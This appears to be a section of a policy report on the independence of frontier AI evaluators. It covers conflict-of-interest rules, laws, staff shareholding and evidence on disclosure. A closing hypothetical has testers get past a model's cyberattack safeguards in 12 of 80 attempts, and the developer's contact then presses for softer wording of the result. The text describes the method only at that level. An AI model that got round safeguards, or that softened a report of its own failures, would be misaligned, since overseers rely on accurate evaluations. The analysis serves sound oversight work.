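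### Proposed rules for individual auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, deals more with the people who carry out an audit. It would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require other team members to disclose theirs. This is laxer than AEF-1, which recuses anyone with shares, but a strict rule can exclude people who would gladly divest if they could. Evaluators recruit from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time.

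Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The rule would keep people who leave a company from having to judge their own work or that of close colleagues. Charnock and colleagues warn that such periods restrict people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. They also point out that American securities rules already define which financial, employment and business ties compromise a financial auditor's independence, which gives writers of AI rules a model to follow.

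Disclosed conflicts would go into public registers. A reader could then look up an auditor before relying on its report, and a journalist could notice that the same people repeatedly assess their former employer. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, similarly recommends complaints procedures, published disciplinary outcomes and public registers of professional bodies' members.

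| Rule | Interest covered | Who must comply | Required action | Public record | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force: AEF-1 | Direct equity, including close family's | Individual evaluators | Recusal | Methods and results | Voluntary |
| In force: METR | Company money, employees' donations, other conflicts | METR | Refuse the money, reduce or disclose the rest | Remaining conflicts, in its reports | METR itself |
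| In force: Apollo | Fees tied to results, other company money, staff's financial interests | Apollo and its staff | Refuse the money, recuse the person | None promised | Apollo itself |
| In force: SecureBio | Fees, company control, other conflicts | SecureBio | Refuse fees tied to results and company control, disclose the rest | Funding and conflicts, in every public report | SecureBio itself |
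| Proposed: Brundage and colleagues | Equity, financial ties, job moves | Auditing firms and their staff | No shares for leads, disclosure, cooling-off periods | Register of conflicts | Loss of accreditation |
| Proposed: Koivula and Tlaie | Payment by the assessed company, long relationships | Companies and evaluators | Pay through a fund, rotate evaluators | Not specified | The fund's entry rules, sanctions for retaliation |
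| Proposed: Kalkar and colleagues | Payment, equity, sale of advice | Companies and evaluators | Pay through a fund, recusal, no advisory work | Statement of result and limits | Law, loss of official status |

Nobody outside an evaluator enforces its current policies. METR and SecureBio at least promise to publish their conflicts, so anyone who discovered an undisclosed one could show that they had broken that promise. If Apollo failed to recuse a shareholder, outsiders would probably never know.

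Kalkar and colleagues also propose banning evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule taken from the American law passed after Enron's collapse. In their open letter of September 2026, the evaluators similarly call for ruling out significant commercial ties. None of the three evaluators' published policies contains a general ban of this kind.

### Independence rules in law

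In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large AI developers starting in 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. But the law names no authority to decide in advance who qualifies. It is also unclear how much a developer can pay an auditor who must remain financially independent. A $2 million fee means little to a large accounting firm but could be half the income of a small nonprofit.

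California has done roughly the opposite. Under SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency can give official status to evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Evaluators that want the status must have it by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the law describes a register but no limit on auditors' financial interests. A register would help enforce such a limit, because the state could remove an auditor who broke it.

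In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code calls for independent external evaluation in some situations. In an undated call for workshop participants, the Commission said that its AI Office was still working with experts on how independent and how qualified these evaluators must be. Until the office settles this, developers have some freedom to decide who counts as independent.

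Proposed laws go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of an evaluator whose independence was compromised. Losing a licence is a much stronger penalty than embarrassment, especially where the law requires developers to hire licensed evaluators.

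### Shares held by people who judge a company's risk

All these rules apply to outsiders. A company's own staff write its risk reports and decide whether its models are safe to release, and they often own its shares. Anthropic says embedded evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but it doesn't apply that rule to employees who make similar judgements.

The argument against such holdings is that someone who may have to recommend stopping the training of a model should not stand to lose a fortune by doing so. Evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, so it is easy to choose the more profitable interpretation in good faith.

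Some Anthropic employees who own its shares have said publicly that the shares have little effect on their decisions. They say they have argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and that they did so without thinking about their own wealth. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check this.

A better reply is that social pressure matters more. Even without shares, an employee would spend her days with colleagues who believe in the company, and would risk her job and friendships by opposing them. This is plausible, but it is a reason to address both problems, and selling shares is far easier than escaping the influence of friends.

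Others defend holding the shares because they plan to give much of the money to charity, perhaps to AI safety, and think the world would be worse off if they refused it. As with the pledge by Karnofsky's wife, a promise to donate doesn't remove the conflict, and an employer that matches donations can make it larger. Suppose an employee owns $4 million in shares and pledges half of them, and her employer adds three shares for each one she gives. She keeps $2 million and her charity expects $8 million. If the share price falls by a quarter, she loses $500,000 and the charity loses $2 million. Without the pledge, the same fall would have cost her $1 million. If she cares a great deal about the charity, the matched pledge gives her more reason to want the company to do well.

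Some shareholders also argue that they are more persuasive inside the company because a costly safety measure would hurt them too. That may be true among colleagues, but outsiders probably find someone without shares easier to believe, particularly when she says a model is safe.

The strongest objection to banning safety staff from owning shares is that it would cut their pay, since shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies. A company could avoid this by paying them the same total in cash. This would be expensive, and cash can't match shares that later increase tenfold, but it would remove most of the financial penalty for working on safety. Paying safety staff in cash wouldn't address the conflicts of executives, who usually own the most shares and have the final say. A company could start with the few people who sign off its risk reports, since their conflicts matter most and paying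 them differently would cost relatively little.

The British government has tried divestment at the top of a public body. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models (later the AI Security Institute). The government said at the time that he had agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that build such models. His case shows that a government can find a knowledgeable investor willing to divest. It is weaker evidence about ordinary employees, who may have most of their savings in one company and be unable to sell. No one can know whether Hogarth would have made different decisions if he had kept his shares.

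### Whether disclosure improves advice

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to adopt, and nearly every policy includes some. But it can make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, some participants guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing them only briefly from a distance. Other participants, who had examined the jars up close, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some of the advisers. The other advisers earned more if the guesses were high.

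Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the researchers disclosed it. Guessers who knew about the incentive allowed for the bias, but not enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 without disclosure, and they earned less than guessers who had not been told.

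Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and may also feel entitled to be biased once they have given a warning. Similarly, an evaluator that states at the top of its report that the developer paid for the work might feel less need to resist a request for gentler wording.

Later experiments are more encouraging. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure could reduce bias when the people receiving the advice were able to punish the adviser. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, apparently because they wanted to say they had nothing to declare.

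Evaluators can often refuse money that would create a conflict of interest, as METR can with a fee or Apollo with a grant, whereas the advisers in the 2005 experiment could not change their incentives. Evaluators also publish under their own names and want people to trust their next report. Disclosure will therefore probably work better for them than it did in the experiment. But readers can only punish a biased evaluator if they detect the bias, and they usually can't when the evidence is closed. This is a good reason to combine disclosure with an outside body that can see the evidence and withdraw an evaluator's licence.

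Kalkar and colleagues suggest that such a body could check evaluators' work the way forensic laboratories are sometimes checked, by mixing simulated cases in with real ones so that analysts don't know when they are being tested. They propose this to test evaluators' competence, but it might also expose bias. An examiner could plant the same flaw in test material from two developers, one of which is the evaluator's best client, and see whether the evaluator describes it equally harshly in both reports.

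### The rules applied to one evaluator

A hypothetical case helps show what each rule does. A nonprofit evaluator gets $600,000 of its $4 million annual income, or 15%, from a developer that pays it to test whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with cyberattacks. One of the evaluator's analysts used to work for the developer and still owns $350,000 of its shares, which she can't sell until it goes public. The developer's main contact for the project worked at the evaluator until five months ago and shared an office with its lead investigator for four years.

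The team gets past the safeguards in 12 of 80 attempts. The contact says the attempts were unusually skilful and asks his old friend to write that the safeguards fail "occasionally" instead of "often".

| Rule | The fee | The analyst's shares | The former colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEF-1's equity rule | Misses it | Recuses her | Misses him |
| METR's policy | Refuses it | Reduces or discloses the conflict | Covers him if the evaluator sees a conflict |
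| Apollo's norms | Allow it if it doesn't depend on the result | Recuse her | Miss him |
| SecureBio's principles | Disclose it | Recuse her, through AEF-1 | Disclose him if the evaluator thinks he is relevant |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposals | Disclose it | Let her take part but not lead | Prevent the problem if the cooling-off period is longer than five months |
| Compulsory pool | Removes the developer's choice of evaluator | Recuses her, if the fund adopts AEF-1's rule | Depends on the committee |

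The analyst's shares are the easiest conflict to detect, but they may be the least serious. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 2%, the analyst would lose $7,000, while the evaluator could lose $600,000 a year if the developer took its contract elsewhere. Yet most of these rules would remove the analyst, and several would allow the contract.

Refusing the fee would remove that worry, but the evaluator would have to find another $600,000 or do less work. It would also still want the developer to invite it back. Under a compulsory pool, the developer couldn't drop the evaluator for writing "often", and the evaluator's best way to get more work would be to impress the committee.

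The former colleague is the hardest to deal with. No money has changed hands between him and the lead investigator, and neither may think of their friendship as a conflict. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict, but a developer has no reason to object to a friendly one. A year-long cooling-off period would have kept him out of the job. It would also have hurt his career somewhat, and it wouldn't help if the two had been friends at university.

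The evaluator can limit the influence of the reviewer with a conflict of interest without waiting for a new rule. It can have someone who doesn't know him handle his comments, and keep a written record of every change he requests. It can also print "12 of 80" alongside whichever adverb it chooses, so readers can judge whether 15% counts as "often".

Recusing the analyst also deprives the team of useful knowledge if she is the only member who knows how the developer builds its safeguards. She might, for example, know of a weakness that the other testers would never think to test. Her colleagues could ask her factual questions in writing but exclude her from the conclusions, much as some grant committees do with a member who knows an applicant.
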